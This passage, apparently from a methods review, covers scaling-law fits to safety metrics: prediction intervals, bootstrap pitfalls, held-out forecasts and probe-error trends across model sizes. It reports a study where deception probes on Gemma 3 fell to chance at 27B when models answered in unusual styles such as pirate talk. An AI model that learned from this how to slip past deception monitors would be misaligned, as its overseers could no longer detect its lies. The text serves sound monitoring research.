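Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that scoring rules explain many abilities that seem to emerge suddenly in large models. *(Mis)Fitting*, a survey of scaling-law papers by Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025), describes such emergence as somewhat controversial. Some irregularities remain under continuous measures. The trend on the Prompt Injection task reverses even though the task is scored by loss rather than pass or fail. Caballero and colleagues fit a test loss that worsens and then improves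 again as translation models get wider, an effect called double descent. Zhao and colleagues still found two groups of Qwen2.5 runs when they replaced accuracy with loss. Changing the metric is therefore a useful check, and a bend that remains afterward deserves more attention.

A bounded metric can also hide a difference. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, trained probes to detect whether Gemma 3 models were answering under an instruction to lie. On ordinary text, the AUROC was at least 0.998 at all four sizes, so there seemed to be no trend. Kumar then had the models answer in eight unusual styles, such as pirate talk or slang. The larger models' probes were more vulnerable, and those for the 27B model fell to chance.

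When Kumar added four of the styles to the training data and tested on the other four, the average AUROC was 0.979 at 4B and 0.983 at 27B. The collapse at 27B disappeared, which supports his conclusion that the decline in larger models came from the narrow training data rather than from size. However, he repeated the test at only two sizes, and both scores are so close to the maximum of 1 that a modest trend in the errors would be hard to see.

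Another of Kumar's experiments shows that choices in the analysis can move a turning point. He limited each probe to a few principal components, the directions in which a model's activations vary most. The table gives the AUROC.

| Components | 1B | 4B | 12B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.609 | 0.661 | 0.804 | 0.672 |
| 3 | 0.816 | 0.963 | 0.845 | 0.819 |
| 5 | 0.908 | 0.981 | 0.938 | 0.990 |
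| 50 | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.994 | 0.999 |

Performance peaks at 12B with one component and at 4B with three. With five, it rises, falls and rises again as models get larger, and with 50 it is flat. A researcher who reported only the one-component result could make a plausible case that deception is easiest to detect in medium-sized models.

### Choices that papers leave out

Readers can judge such a case only if they know which choices the researchers made. Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer reviewed 51 papers on scaling, most of them about training or validation loss, and found that many leave out the details needed to reproduce a fit.

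| Of 51 papers | Number |
|---|---|
| State a scaling law with numbers | 45 |
| Describe how they evaluated the models | 29 |
| Describe how they fitted the curve | 28 |
| Provide analysis code | 19 |
| Provide scores or model checkpoints | 17 |

Many papers did not report how many data points they used. Those that did used between 4 and several hundred. A few drew a line of best fit without explaining how they obtained it. The survey also found no agreement on how far beyond the data a law can be trusted.

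Differences in training setup and parameter counting can change a conclusion about scaling. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues found that training data should grow more slowly than model size. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues found that the two should grow at about the same rate. They disagreed even though both teams had far more runs than a typical safety study. Later work traced the disagreement largely to the learning-rate schedule, other training settings and which parameters each team counted.

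For a safety trend with five sizes, researchers can publish the score at every size and seed in one small table, and list the curves and metrics they tried in a sentence or two. Readers can then refit the data with a floor or a turning point and check whether the forecast still holds. Two thirds of the papers in the survey provided neither scores nor checkpoints.

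## How wide the uncertainty on an extrapolation is

Even when the curve is the right one, a few noisy points leave its height and slope uncertain, and forecasts become less certain further from the measured sizes. A forecast therefore needs an interval, which is often wider than readers expect when the fit uses only three or four sizes.

### The average model and the next model

A confidence interval for the curve covers the average result a developer would get from training many models of the target size with different seeds. A prediction interval covers the measured result of one new model, which will differ from that average. A safety team usually needs the prediction interval because it will deploy one particular model.

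For a straight line on logarithmic axes, the 95% prediction interval is

ŷ ± t(m−2) s √(1 + 1/m + (x* − x̄)²/Sxx),

where ŷ is the forecast in log units, x* is the log of the target size, and the other symbols have the same meaning as in the slope formula. The 1 under the root stands for the new model's own deviation. The other two terms are the uncertainty of the line, and without the 1 the formula gives the confidence interval.

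Those two terms come from the leverages, which measure how far an error at each size shifts the forecast. For five sizes from 1B to 100B and a forecast at a trillion parameters, the leverages are −0.6, −0.2, 0.2, 0.6 and 1. Their squares sum to 1.8, so the total under the root is 2.8. The new model's own deviation makes up about a third of the variance, and the rest comes from uncertainty in the fitted line.

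The interval is in log units, so its bounds are the forecast multiplied and divided by the same factor. The table gives that factor for model sizes spaced evenly on a log scale over a 100-fold range, with a target 10 times the size of the largest.

| Sizes | Average model, scatter 0.1 | One new model, scatter 0.1 | One new model, scatter 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7.0 | 10 | 100 |
| 4 | 1.9 | 2.1 | 4.5 |
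| 5 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 2.9 |
| 7 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| 10 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.9 |

In the invented family, whose failure rate extrapolates to 16% at a trillion parameters, five sizes with a scatter of 0.1 would give an interval from 9% to 27%. Three sizes would give 1.6% to 163%. With three sizes, s is also so unreliable that, if the true scatter is 0.1, the calculated factor will fall between 1.15 and 94 in 90% of samples.

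The band widens slowly with distance. For five sizes with a scatter of 0.1, the factor is 1.5 at 100B, 1.7 at a trillion parameters, 2.0 at ten trillion and 2.4 at a hundred trillion. Few people would trust a forecast three orders of magnitude beyond the data to within a factor of 2.4. The figure is that low because the formula assumes the line stays straight the whole way.

### The Gemma 3 trend at 270B

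Extending the straight line through the four Gemma 3 rates from Deniz and colleagues gives an unsafe rate of 32% for a hypothetical 270B model. Multiplying the t multiplier of 4.30, the s of 0.168 and the root of 1.90 gives a half-width of 1.37 in log units, or a factor of 3.9. The 95% prediction interval therefore runs from 8% to 125%.

An unsafe rate of 125% is impossible. The line fitted in log-odds can't exceed 100%, and it forecast 29%, with an interval from 8% to 66%. This is more sensible but still vague, since the 270B model could be about as safe as the 4B model or could fail on two prompts in three.

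The confidence interval for the average 270B model is not much narrower, at 10% to 102% on logarithmic axes. Fitting more sizes would narrow the prediction interval but still leave it wide. Ten sizes over the same range, with the same scatter and fitted line, would give a prediction interval of 17% to 58%.

Researchers sometimes ask instead at what model size a failure rate will reach a threshold, such as 50%. The Gemma data don't give an upper limit on that size, because the 95% interval for the slope just includes zero, and if the true slope is zero, the rate never reaches 50%.

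### Bands for curved fits

The t-based interval is exact for a straight line with Gaussian scatter. Curves with a floor or a break have no exact interval formula, so researchers use approximations, all of which work poorly with few model sizes.

The most common is the delta method. It treats the curve as if its forecast changed in a straight line when the fitted constants change a little. *Scaling Laws for Robust Comparison of Open Foundation Language-Vision Models and Datasets* gives the usual formula,

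variance of the forecast = Jᵀ Cov(θ̂) J,

where θ̂ is the list of fitted constants, Cov(θ̂) describes how uncertain they are and how their errors go together, and J lists how much the forecast changes with each constant. The square root of this variance, times a t multiplier, is the half-width. For an image-recognition model trained on about four times as many image-text pairs as any in the fit, the study forecast an accuracy of 79.6%, with an interval from 78.8% to 80.4%. Another team had measured 79.2%.

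That is a good forecast, but the interval covers only the uncertainty in the curve, since the formula has no term for the new model's own scatter. One correct forecast is also weak evidence of how often such intervals contain the actual result. The study fitted a four-constant curve to measurements from 15 model configurations and 11 amounts of training data. A safety researcher who fitted the same curve to five sizes would have one degree of freedom and a multiplier of 12.7.

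The delta method also gives symmetric intervals, even when symmetry doesn't make sense. Applied to the Gemma rate itself instead of its logarithm, it gives a prediction interval at 270B of −12% to 75%. The problem is worse for floors. Suppose a probe's error rate falls from 20% at 1B to 7.3% at 100B, on its way to a floor of 3%. With five model sizes and a scatter of 0.1, the delta method puts the floor at 3%, plus or minus 22 percentage points. But a floor can't be below zero, and it is unlikely to be far above the lowest measured rate.

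The bootstrap avoids this approximation by refitting the curve to many resampled datasets. But resampling four model sizes often leaves only two different ones, and the line then passes exactly through both points. For Gemma 3, the resulting 95% interval for the line at 270B runs from 12% to 82%. The lower limit comes from the line through the 12B and 27B models, and the upper limit from the line through the 4B and 12B models, so each depends on only two neighbouring models even though the interval looks reasonable.

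With a three-constant curve and five sizes, about 10% of redrawn sets contain too few distinct sizes to fit the curve, and another 48% contain only three, so the curve passes exactly through all three points. Some analysts keep the sizes fixed and redraw the residuals instead. This avoids the failed fits, but the residuals are smaller than the true scatter because the line was fitted to the same points. With four sizes and a straight line, they are typically about 0.7 times the true scatter.

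Profile likelihood tests possible forecasts one at a time. The researcher fixes the forecast at, say, 40%, adjusts the constants to fit the measured points as well as possible, and checks how much worse the fit is than without that restriction. The interval contains every forecast that doesn't make the fit much worse. It can be wider on one side of the best forecast than the other, which suits a trend with a floor or a ceiling.

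Deciding what counts as "much worse" is difficult. The standard cutoff comes from large-sample theory. For a straight line with Gaussian scatter, its nominal 95% intervals contain the line's true height only 79% of the time with four model sizes and 84% with five. With five sizes, the standard cutoff accepts fits with up to 2.2 times the smallest possible squared error, but the correct cutoff, based on the t distribution, accepts up to 4.4 times. The t-based cutoff gives the right coverage for a straight line and usually improves it for mild curves.

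Bayesian methods add information from outside the data through a prior, a distribution of plausible values for each constant. A prior can rule out negative floors and rates above 100%. With few model sizes, though, the forecast depends heavily on the prior. Four points far above a floor contain almost no information about where the floor is, so the estimated floor will largely be the one the researcher assumed. Showing the forecast under two different priors reveals this dependence.

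A researcher can also use data from other model families, and these are often more useful for estimating the scatter than the slope. With three sizes, most of the uncertainty comes from not knowing the scatter. If the researcher knew from other families that the scatter was 0.1, the factor of 10 in the table would drop to 1.4.

Deniz and colleagues also tested three dense Qwen3.5 models. These add only one degree of freedom, but pooling their scatter with Gemma's narrows the Gemma interval at 270B from 8–125% to 13–77%. Pooling assumes that both families have the same scatter, which is doubtful. The Qwen3.5 models gave so few unsafe answers that prompt sampling alone should add 20% to 25% noise to each rate, far more than in Gemma.

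Extrapolating with slopes borrowed from other model families is riskier. In Wu and Wei, probe error fell with model size in three families, with slopes of about −0.10, −0.22 and −0.40. Those slopes could be used to forecast a probe's error in a fourth family at ten times the one size where it has been measured. If slopes vary normally between families, the 95% prediction interval for that forecast covers a factor of 5.6 in either direction. The sample size for pooled slopes is the number of families, so three families are as small a sample as three model sizes.

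### The Chinchilla intervals

Intervals can be far too narrow even when a team has hundreds of training runs. The best-known case is the 2022 study by Hoffmann and colleagues, usually called Chinchilla. They trained more than 400 models, from 70M to over 16B parameters, and fitted the five-constant law for loss shown earlier, in which α is the exponent for model size and β the exponent for training data. Under this law, the best model size grows in proportion to training compute raised to the power a = β/(α + β). They reported an interval for a from 0.454 to 0.455.

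Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, tried to reproduce this result. They reconstructed part of the data from a published figure, which gave them 240 runs after they dropped five outliers. They refitted the law to 4,000 resampled sets of these runs and found a standard error of 0.018 for the exponent. Their 80% interval was about 0.05 wide, about 50 times as wide as the published one. Since standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of runs, they calculated that an interval as narrow as the published one would take about 600,000 runs, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues probably had between 400 and 500.

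One of the original study's lead authors later explained the cause. The team had averaged the errors over the runs instead of adding them up, which made the optimizer, the routine that searches for the best constants, stop too early. The same thing happened during the bootstrap, so the constants barely moved from their starting values and all the redrawn sets gave nearly the same result.

*Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) repeated the check with a more precise method of reading the figure and found an interval about 0.045 wide. It reproduced the narrow interval by starting each redrawn fit from the original fit's solution, a common way to save time. The paper offers this as an innocent explanation for the published interval. Besiroglu and colleagues give a different explanation, but in both, the redrawn fits stay too close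 to where they started.

The early stopping affected the forecast as well as its interval. The published constants implied that a large model should train on about 70 tokens per parameter. Hoffmann and colleagues had trained Chinchilla on 20, which agreed with their other two methods. The refit by Besiroglu and colleagues also gave about 20, but for training runs of 10²⁶ operations or more, it was consistent with anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter.

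A safety researcher can catch this kind of error by checking the bootstrap against the slope formula. If a bootstrap over four or five model sizes gives a slope interval much narrower than t(m−2) s/√Sxx, the bootstrap is probably wrong.

### When the curve is wrong

Every band described so far assumes that the fitted curve has the right shape. If it doesn't, the band can exclude the true value even when the data have no noise. In the earlier example of two kinds of failure added together, a straight-line fit predicted a failure rate of 9.7% at a trillion parameters, with a 95% prediction interval of 5% to 18%, but the true rate was 29%.

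The next table compares forecasts from three curves for this example and for Gemma 3, with 95% prediction intervals in brackets.

| Curve | Gemma 3 at 270B, four sizes | Sum of two failures at 1T, five sizes |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line on log axes | 32% (8% to 125%) | 9.7% (5% to 18%) |
| Line in log-odds | 29% (8% to 66%) | 9.6% (5% to 17%) |
| Quadratic in log size | 20% (no useful limits) | 21% (13% to 33%) |

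For Gemma, the three forecasts lie well inside the bands of the two lines, so noise matters more than the choice of curve. The quadratic leaves only one degree of freedom, and its interval covers a factor of about 60 million in each direction. For the sum of two failures, the quadratic's forecast is above the upper limits of both lines' bands. A constant plus a power law, the true form in this example, fits the five points exactly and forecasts 29%. These curves' forecasts differ by up to a factor of 3, while the band around the straight line covers a factor of only 1.9.

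The spread can exceed the band because more model sizes and less scatter always narrow the band of a given curve, but narrow the spread only if they rule out some of the curves. Curves that differ mainly beyond the largest model can all still fit the data. Better measurements therefore make it more likely that the choice of curve dominates the uncertainty. It is therefore worth reporting the lowest and highest forecasts from the plausible curves next to the band, along with each curve's own band where it has enough degrees of freedom.

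Floors are the most common source of such disagreement. The probe error that falls from 20% to 7.3% toward a 3% floor is hard to tell from a power law with no floor. If both curves pass through the same end points, they never differ by more than 5% in relative terms between 1B and 100B. At a trillion parameters, the curve with a floor gives 5.1% and the power law gives 4.4%. At ten trillion, they give 4.1% and 2.6%. A researcher therefore can't tell from these five sizes whether scale alone will bring the error below 3%.

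The same problem explains why the independent fits in *Small-Scale Experiments* diverged far beyond the data. The estimated floor varied greatly from one set of runs to the next. Close to the data this hardly matters, because the falling part of the fitted curve compensates for errors in the floor. Far beyond the data only the floor is left, so the forecasts differ as much as the estimated floors do. The paper concludes that these estimates are unreliable until the curve visibly starts to level off.

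In the case study on normalization layers, which design eventually won depended on whether the fit gave the two designs a shared floor or separate ones. Both versions of the fit predicted the held-out 134M models about equally well, so a successful test at four times the largest fitted size could not settle which design would win.

Even with a single type of curve, fits that match the data almost equally well can give very different forecasts. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, developed an algorithm to find the full range of these forecasts. It divides the possible values of the curve's constants into boxes and calculates the best fit that each box could contain. It discards boxes that can't contain a fit close to the best one found so far, and splits the others into smaller boxes. Among the fits that remain, it looks for the highest and lowest forecasts.

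On synthetic data, they found two fits whose fitting errors were both within 1% of the smallest possible. At 300 times the largest training compute, the two differed by a factor of 74.6 in the compute needed to reach the same loss. They also fitted the five-constant Chinchilla law to four published series of training runs, where fits at least as good as the standard search's differed by factors of 14 to 146 in compute. Some of that range comes from poor searching, since the standard search ended with a fitting error between 2% and 180% above the minimum. But the full algorithm was too slow for five constants, and the simpler search they used instead may have missed even more extreme fits.

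These factors look so large partly because they measure compute rather than loss. Where a curve is nearly flat, a small difference in loss corresponds to a large difference in compute. For the same reason, a forecast of the model size at which a failure rate drops below 1% would vary much more than a forecast of the rate at a fixed size.

Mlodozeniec and Frei recommend reporting the whole range of forecasts from near-best fits instead of a single curve. That range is not a 95% interval, because they choose by hand how much worse than the best a fit may be, and their method ignores the slight variation in measured loss between seeds. For ordinary least squares with three constants, a 95% interval would accept fits with a squared error up to about 16% above the minimum if there were 30 points, and up to more than ten times the minimum if there were five. A range based on a 1% tolerance would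 therefore be much too narrow for a safety trend fitted to a handful of model sizes.

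## How forecasts from a few small models have turned out

A prediction interval is reliable only if its assumptions hold, and a handful of model sizes provide little evidence of whether they do. A more direct way to test a forecast is to fit the trend to all but the largest model, predict that model's result and compare the prediction with the measurement. Researchers have done this for pretraining loss, benchmark scores and, most recently, the error of safety probes.

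### Testing a forecast on a held-out size

As a small example, the table gives three forecasts of the unsafe rate for Gemma 3 27B, calculated from the SSP-Bench rates for the 1B, 4B and 12B models.

| Method | Forecast for 27B | Error in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Line through all three sizes, log axes | 19.5% | +5.0 |
| Line through 4B and 12B only, log axes | 24.0% | +9.5 |
| No change from 12B | 15.6% | +1.1 |

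The measured rate was 14.5%, so the forecast of no change was by far the most accurate. This is only one trial, and an unusually high reading at 12B would explain the result. The fitted line still passes a formal test, because its 95% prediction interval runs from 0.9% to more than 400% and so includes almost any possible measurement.

A held-out test therefore needs simple baselines. One is a "no change" forecast, which predicts that the held-out model will have the same result as the largest fitted model. This forecast is hard to beat when the held-out model is only two or three times larger. If a fitted law can't beat it, the test gives no reason to prefer the law.

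A line through the last two sizes is also a useful comparison, because it follows a bend that the full fit averages out. In the earlier example of two kinds of failure added together, a straight line through the first four sizes forecasts 5.8% at 100B, a line through the last two forecasts 6.6%, and the true rate is 7.9%. The four-size line still passes because its interval extends to 8.5%, but at a trillion parameters it forecasts 7% when the true rate is 29%. The closer forecast from the last two sizes is a hint that the trend is bending upwards, though it would be a weak one with noisy data.

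Researchers should record the forecast, the curve and the tolerance before they measure the held-out model. Otherwise they can try several curves and report the one that came closest. If each of four curves had an independent 30% chance of landing within the tolerance, there would be a 76% chance that at least one did.

A held-out size also stops being a fair test once someone has used it to choose the method. *Small-Scale Experiments* therefore fits on models of 4M to 34M parameters, compares methods on models of 67M to 134M, and keeps the 268M models for a final test. Forcing the exponents for model size and data to be equal slightly improved the forecast at 268M but worsened the forecasts for the middle sizes, so a team with only one held-out size would have seen only one of these results.

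One successful forecast is weak evidence that a method is reliable. To show with 95% confidence that forecasts land within the tolerance at least 80% of the time, a team would need 14 independent successes in a row. A family with four model sizes allows only one forecast from a three-size fit, so a team would have to test the method on many families and many measurements.

### Over a thousand fits to pretraining loss

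Choshen and colleagues ran the largest collection of such tests. They gathered losses from 485 pretrained models in more than 40 families and fitted over 1,000 scaling laws. In each family, they fitted the five-constant law for loss to every size except the largest, then compared its forecasts with the losses from the later part of the largest model's training run.

They report that the best relative error a law typically achieves is 4%, about the same as the variation between restarts. They also argue that a law with an error of up to 20% can still be useful for choosing between training methods, because published experiments often report differences of that size.

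The fitted laws clearly beat the simplest baseline, which assumed that the target would do no better than the best smaller model and had an average error of 18%. In the GPT-3, Gopher and OPT families, the four smallest models were enough to predict the largest with an error below 10%. In Pythia, forecasts remained reliable for a target 34 times the size of the largest fitted model, although the very smallest Pythia models were poor predictors.

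Choshen and colleagues found that adding models generally improved the forecast, even when those models were small, and they call five models "a safe bet". They fitted the law to losses from checkpoints throughout each training run, so five models gave them far more than five data points. The forecasts became significantly worse when they used only the end of each run. They also recommend dropping the earliest checkpoints. For some models, including OPT and Pythia, ignoring checkpoints from the first 10 billion training tokens cut the error from over 15% to between 4% and 10%.

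A safety researcher usually has one score per finished model, and five scores would leave no degrees of freedom when fitting a law with five constants. Pretraining loss is also smoother than most safety scores. The advice to use five models is therefore better read as a minimum for a smooth quantity measured many times per model, and forecasting a refusal rate may require more models.

### How one odd model spoils a small fit

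Adding models to a fit doesn't always improve the forecast. In the Pythia results, Choshen and colleagues found that one group of models gave poor forecasts, and adding larger models didn't reduce the error until the fit included enough other models. Replacing the group's largest model with the next size up also removed the problem.

Fits to only a few models are fragile because each model's result strongly affects the forecast. With four evenly spaced sizes and a forecast one step beyond the largest, a 10% error in the largest model's result shifts the forecast by about 10%. With eight sizes, the same error shifts it by about 5%.

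In small model families, cross-validation can easily identify the wrong model as the outlier. This can happen, for example, when the measured value for the third of four sizes is 10% too high and the other three lie exactly on a line.

| Model left out | Miss when the others predict it | Resulting error in the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 5% |
| Smallest | 3% | 3% |
| Second | 3% | 5% |
| Third, the odd one | 10% | 0% |
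| Largest | 13% | 18% |

The biggest model has the largest prediction error because the third model, an outlier next to it in size, tilts the line used to predict it. Removing the biggest model because of that error makes the forecast much worse, whereas removing the third would have corrected it completely.

Choshen and colleagues found something similar with real models. In 58% of cases, dropping the model with the worst cross-validation result hurt the forecast more than dropping any other model. A poor cross-validation score is therefore a reason to check the training records or repeat a run, but not to drop the model.

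### Probe error one size ahead

Wu and Wei tested forecasts of probe error, a quantity that safety teams use. They measured it for the truth task described earlier, where the slope was −0.22 over seven Qwen2.5 sizes, and for sycophancy, policy violations, harmful requests, jailbreaks and prompt injections. They used two types of probe and 20 base models from five families.

For each task and probe, a power law was fitted to the three or more smallest models in a family and used to predict the error of the next larger model. Of the 72 forecasts, 48 were for Qwen2.5 and the rest for Qwen3.5 and Gemma-4. The power law came within 0.02 of the measured error in 72% of cases and within 0.05 in 97%. A straight line through the two largest fitted models, using error rather than its logarithm, came within 0.02 in 54%.

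These are good results, but the test is easy. Each target was only about two to three times the size of the largest fitted model, and a tolerance of 0.02 is large compared with the errors being forecast. On the truth task, the 72B model had an error of 0.056, so a forecast could be wrong by a third and still count as a success. The fitted law implies that error falls by only 0.011 between 32B and 72B, so if both models lay on the line, a forecast of no change would also pass.

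In an appendix, Wu and Wei count how many of each method's forecasts fell within 25% of the measured error. The law succeeded in 52 of 72 cases, compared with 35 for assuming no change and 31 for the two-point line. The law's lead over assuming no change was 24 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 8 to 39. Because many forecasts share models and tasks, Wu and Wei calculated this interval by resampling whole combinations of task, probe and family instead of single forecasts. The law's median error was still sizeable at 19%, compared with 26% for assuming no change.

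On Qwen2.5, the number of forecasts within 0.02 rose from 7 of 12 with three fitted sizes to 10 of 12 with six. This is consistent with more sizes helping, but the difference could easily be chance (Fisher's exact test gives p = 0.37). A paired test would be more suitable because the 12 combinations of task and probe are the same each time, but even the most favourable pairing gives p = 0.25. Some of the improvement may also come from an easier target, since the three-size fits predict the 7B model and the six-size fits predict the 72B model, where the error is smaller and changes less from one size to the next.

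The slopes are better evidence that the number of sizes matters. Wu and Wei fitted a slope to every set of consecutive Qwen2.5 sizes on the truth task.

| Adjacent sizes in the fit | Number of fits | Largest size divided by smallest | Range of slopes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 1.9–3.1 | +0.081 to −0.572 |
| 3 | 5 | 4.3–6.2 | −0.102 to −0.284 |
| 4 | 4 | 9.5–15.4 | −0.169 to −0.246 |
| 5 | 3 | 21–30 | −0.175 to −0.235 |
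| 6 | 2 | 47–66 | −0.201 to −0.205 |
| 7 | 1 | 147 | −0.216 |

A slope fitted to only two model sizes can have the wrong sign. All the fits with three or more sizes have the right sign, but the steepest three-size slope is nearly three times the shallowest. The slopes become more consistent once the sizes span about a factor of ten. The table can't separate the effect of more sizes from that of a wider range, and the fits to longer runs of sizes agree partly because they share most of their models.

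The paper's claim that the law holds in every family is weaker for OLMo-3 and Ministral-3. OLMo-3 has only two points, which a line always fits exactly, and Ministral-3 has three. Neither family had enough sizes for a held-out test.

### Probe error a decade ahead

In a harder test in another appendix, Wu and Wei fitted the law to Qwen2.5 models of 0.5B, 1.5B and 3B and predicted the results for the four larger ones, for 11 combinations of task and probe. The next table shows how many forecasts were within 0.02 of the measured value at the largest number of training labels.

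| Predicted model | Size relative to 3B | Power law | No change from 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 2.5 times | 7 of 11 | 7 of 11 |
| 14B | 4.8 times | 8 of 11 | 3 of 11 |
| 32B | 11 times | 7 of 11 | 3 of 11 |
| 72B | 24 times | 8 of 11 | 2 of 11 |

At 7B, the fitted law and a forecast of no change did equally well, so a test that stopped there would have shown no benefit from fitting a curve. At 32B and 72B together, which are more than ten times the size of the fitted models, the law succeeded in 15 of 22 cases and the no-change forecast in 5. The 95% interval for the difference in success rates is wide, from 9 to 77 percentage points, because there are only 11 combinations and all use the same models.

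Most of the law's advantage seems to come from the logarithmic axes. A line through the 1.5B and 3B models succeeded in 13 of the 22 cases with error on a log scale, while a line through all three models succeeded in only 3 with error on an ordinary scale. For these long forecasts, choosing a suitable scale mattered far more than adding a third model.

Forecasts from three models did well here because the measurements are unusually regular. On the truth task, the seven Qwen2.5 models scatter around their line by about 0.1, or 10%. With that much scatter, a forecast from the three smallest models should typically miss by about 0.02 at 72B, so a success rate near 70% is unsurprising. But a researcher who had only those three models and estimated the same scatter from them would have to report a 95% interval extending a factor of about 60 in each direction. Past forecasts of the same measurement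 help narrow this interval because they show how much scatter to expect.

This record applies to probes trained on base models with the full set of labels. When Wu and Wei forecast results for every number of training labels, only 39% of the 214 forecasts for 32B and 72B came within 0.02 of the actual result. They also trained probes on the Qwen2.5-Instruct models, which had further training after pretraining. The law fitted to the base models overestimated the error of these probes in all 56 comparisons, by 0.084 on average. When they fitted a law to the Instruct models instead, all four forecasts for the next model size came within 0.02. A team that plans to monitor a chat model should therefore fit its law to chat models.

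Probe error also measures how well a probe can read a model's activations, not how often the model misbehaves. Its regular trend does not guarantee that rates of sycophancy or successful jailbreaks would be as predictable for models ten times larger.

### Benchmark scores are less regular

Benchmark scores are closer to many safety scores than pretraining loss is, because they also measure behaviour on a specific task. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 benchmark tasks from an earlier scaling study, plotting each score against pretraining loss. Improvement was smooth and predictable on only 18 tasks, or 39%. On the other 28, scores got worse with scale, changed direction, jumped suddenly, varied too much to fit well or showed no trend.

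Lourie and colleagues judged how well the points followed a simple curve, with loss rather than model size on the horizontal axis. They didn't forecast held-out sizes, so 61% isn't the share of forecasts that fail. But most of these tasks didn't have a smooth trend, so a team can't take one for granted on a new test.

The shape of a trend also depended on details of the experiment. The original study and a second one shared ten tasks, and Lourie and colleagues highlight three whose trends differed. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, changed direction with scale in one study and improved steadily in the other, which used a different number of answer choices. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, seemed to have no trend in one study because the models covered too narrow a range of losses, but the trend was clearer in the study with a wider range. The trend on a safety test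 could easily change in the same ways if a researcher rewrote the prompts or left out the weakest models.

Carefully designed forecasts of benchmark scores can still work well. In *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained models at four sizes from 190M to 1.3B parameters, with four amounts of data at each size. They used these to predict the scores of a 7B and a 13B model on eight multiple-choice tasks. The 13B model was ten times the size of the largest small model. In total, the 16 small runs took less than 1% of the compute used for the two targets.

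Each forecast had two steps. The first step used model size and training data to predict the task loss, which measures how much probability a model assigns to the correct answer. The second used an S-shaped curve to convert that loss into accuracy. On four of the eight tasks, the forecasts for the 7B and 13B models were both within 2 percentage points of the measured accuracy. The average error over all eight tasks was 3.8 points for the 7B model and 4.2 for the 13B model. Predicting accuracy directly from size and data gave average errors above 30 points.

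The gain from the intermediate step is large, but the two curves have nine constants in total, too many for a researcher to fit with four released models and one score for each. Bhagia and colleagues fitted them using 16 runs and about 1,400 checkpoints.

The researchers also left two tasks, BoolQ and WinoGrande, out of the main set because the results were noisy. The best intermediate measure varied by task. On ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult science questions, the forecast for the 7B model was off by 16.9% with task loss and by 1.4% with loss on general web text. On MMLU, a broad exam, task loss worked better. Without earlier tests on similar tasks, a team wouldn't know which measure to choose until it had trained the large model.

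A forecast can also be correct because its errors cancel out. Bhagia and colleagues analysed BoolQ separately and found that the predicted loss for the 7B model was off by 11.4%, but the predicted accuracy was off by only 1.8%. Each step of a multi-step forecast is therefore worth checking.

They also measured how much the task loss varied over the last ten checkpoints of one 1.3B run. Across ten tasks, greater variation went with a larger error in the accuracy forecast (correlation 0.82). A safety score that varies a lot between neighbouring checkpoints of a small model is therefore probably a poor candidate for a long forecast.

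The format of the test matters too. Bhagia and colleagues scored the models by which answer they gave the highest probability. They note that models need several billion parameters to handle the more familiar format, in which the prompt lists the options and the model replies with a letter. No model in a series that stopped at 1.3B could handle that format.

### Ranking two options instead of forecasting a score

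A team choosing between two training recipes only needs to know which will do better in the large model. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) tested how well small models predict this. They trained models on 25 datasets at 14 sizes from 4M to 1B parameters. For each pair of datasets, they checked whether small models correctly predicted which one would produce the 1B model with the better average score across ten benchmarks and three seeds.

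Magnusson and colleagues ranked datasets by the scores of models at one small size, such as 150M parameters. This ranking identified the better dataset in about 80% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. They also tried eight ways of fitting a curve to three or more sizes and comparing the extrapolated scores. None of these identified the better dataset more often than ranking at a single size with the same compute.

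This makes sense if most datasets keep roughly the same ranking as models grow. Both models in a comparison are the same size, so the effect of size cancels out. Extrapolating from several sizes adds noise and takes more compute than testing one size.

Comparing safety-training recipes at a single model size can favor the wrong one when their trends cross. Suppose one recipe gives a failure rate of 4% at 10B, rising with a log-log slope of 0.3, while another gives a constant 5%. The first looks better at 10B, but at 100B it fails on 8% of prompts. With five sizes spanning a factor of 100 for each recipe and a scatter of 0.1, the 95% interval for the difference in slopes would be about ±0.10, narrow enough to detect the difference of 0.3. With a smaller difference in slopes or more scatter, the extra sizes might not help.

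Wu and Wei found a case where fitting curves did improve the choice of probe. One of their two types of probe works better with few training labels and the other with many. For the 32B model on the truth task, laws fitted to the smaller models predicted that the better choice would change at 9,300 labels, and it changed at 9,100. Over 200 randomly drawn combinations of model and label count, using the laws led to the better probe, or one within 0.005 of it, in 82% of cases, compared with 68% for a fixed rule that switched probes at 10,000 labels. Many of these combinations share models and data, so they are not 200 independent tests. But the label count at which the better probe changes does shift as models grow, so the laws had a real pattern to fit.

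## What supports a claim that an effect grows, shrinks or stays flat

Most safety papers that compare model sizes claim that a problem grows, shrinks or stays flat as models get larger, without forecasting a number. Each of these claims rules out a different range of slopes, so each needs different evidence. If the data support none of the three, the right verdict is "undetermined".

### A four-way rule

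The conclusion depends on the interval for the slope and on an equivalence margin, δ, which is the steepest slope that still counts as flat. The researcher chooses δ before seeing the results.

| Verdict | What the data must show |
|---|---|
| Flat | The 90% interval lies entirely between −δ and δ |
| Grows | The trend isn't flat, and the 95% interval lies entirely above zero |
| Shrinks | The trend isn't flat, and the 95% interval lies entirely below zero |
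| Undetermined | None of the above |

The rule checks whether a trend is flat first because a trend can be real but too small to matter. If the interval runs from 0.02 to 0.06 and δ, the smallest trend the researcher decided to care about, is 0.09, the problem grows with model size, but by too little to matter, so the rule calls the trend flat. A stricter version, which calls a trend growth only if the whole interval lies above δ, suits a claim that the growth is large enough to matter.

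The 95% interval for the Gemma 3 safety trend runs from −0.002 to 0.58. Because it includes zero, the verdict is undetermined. The 90% interval runs from 0.09 to 0.49, so a researcher who switched to 90% after seeing the data could report growth. The level of the interval therefore also has to be fixed in advance.

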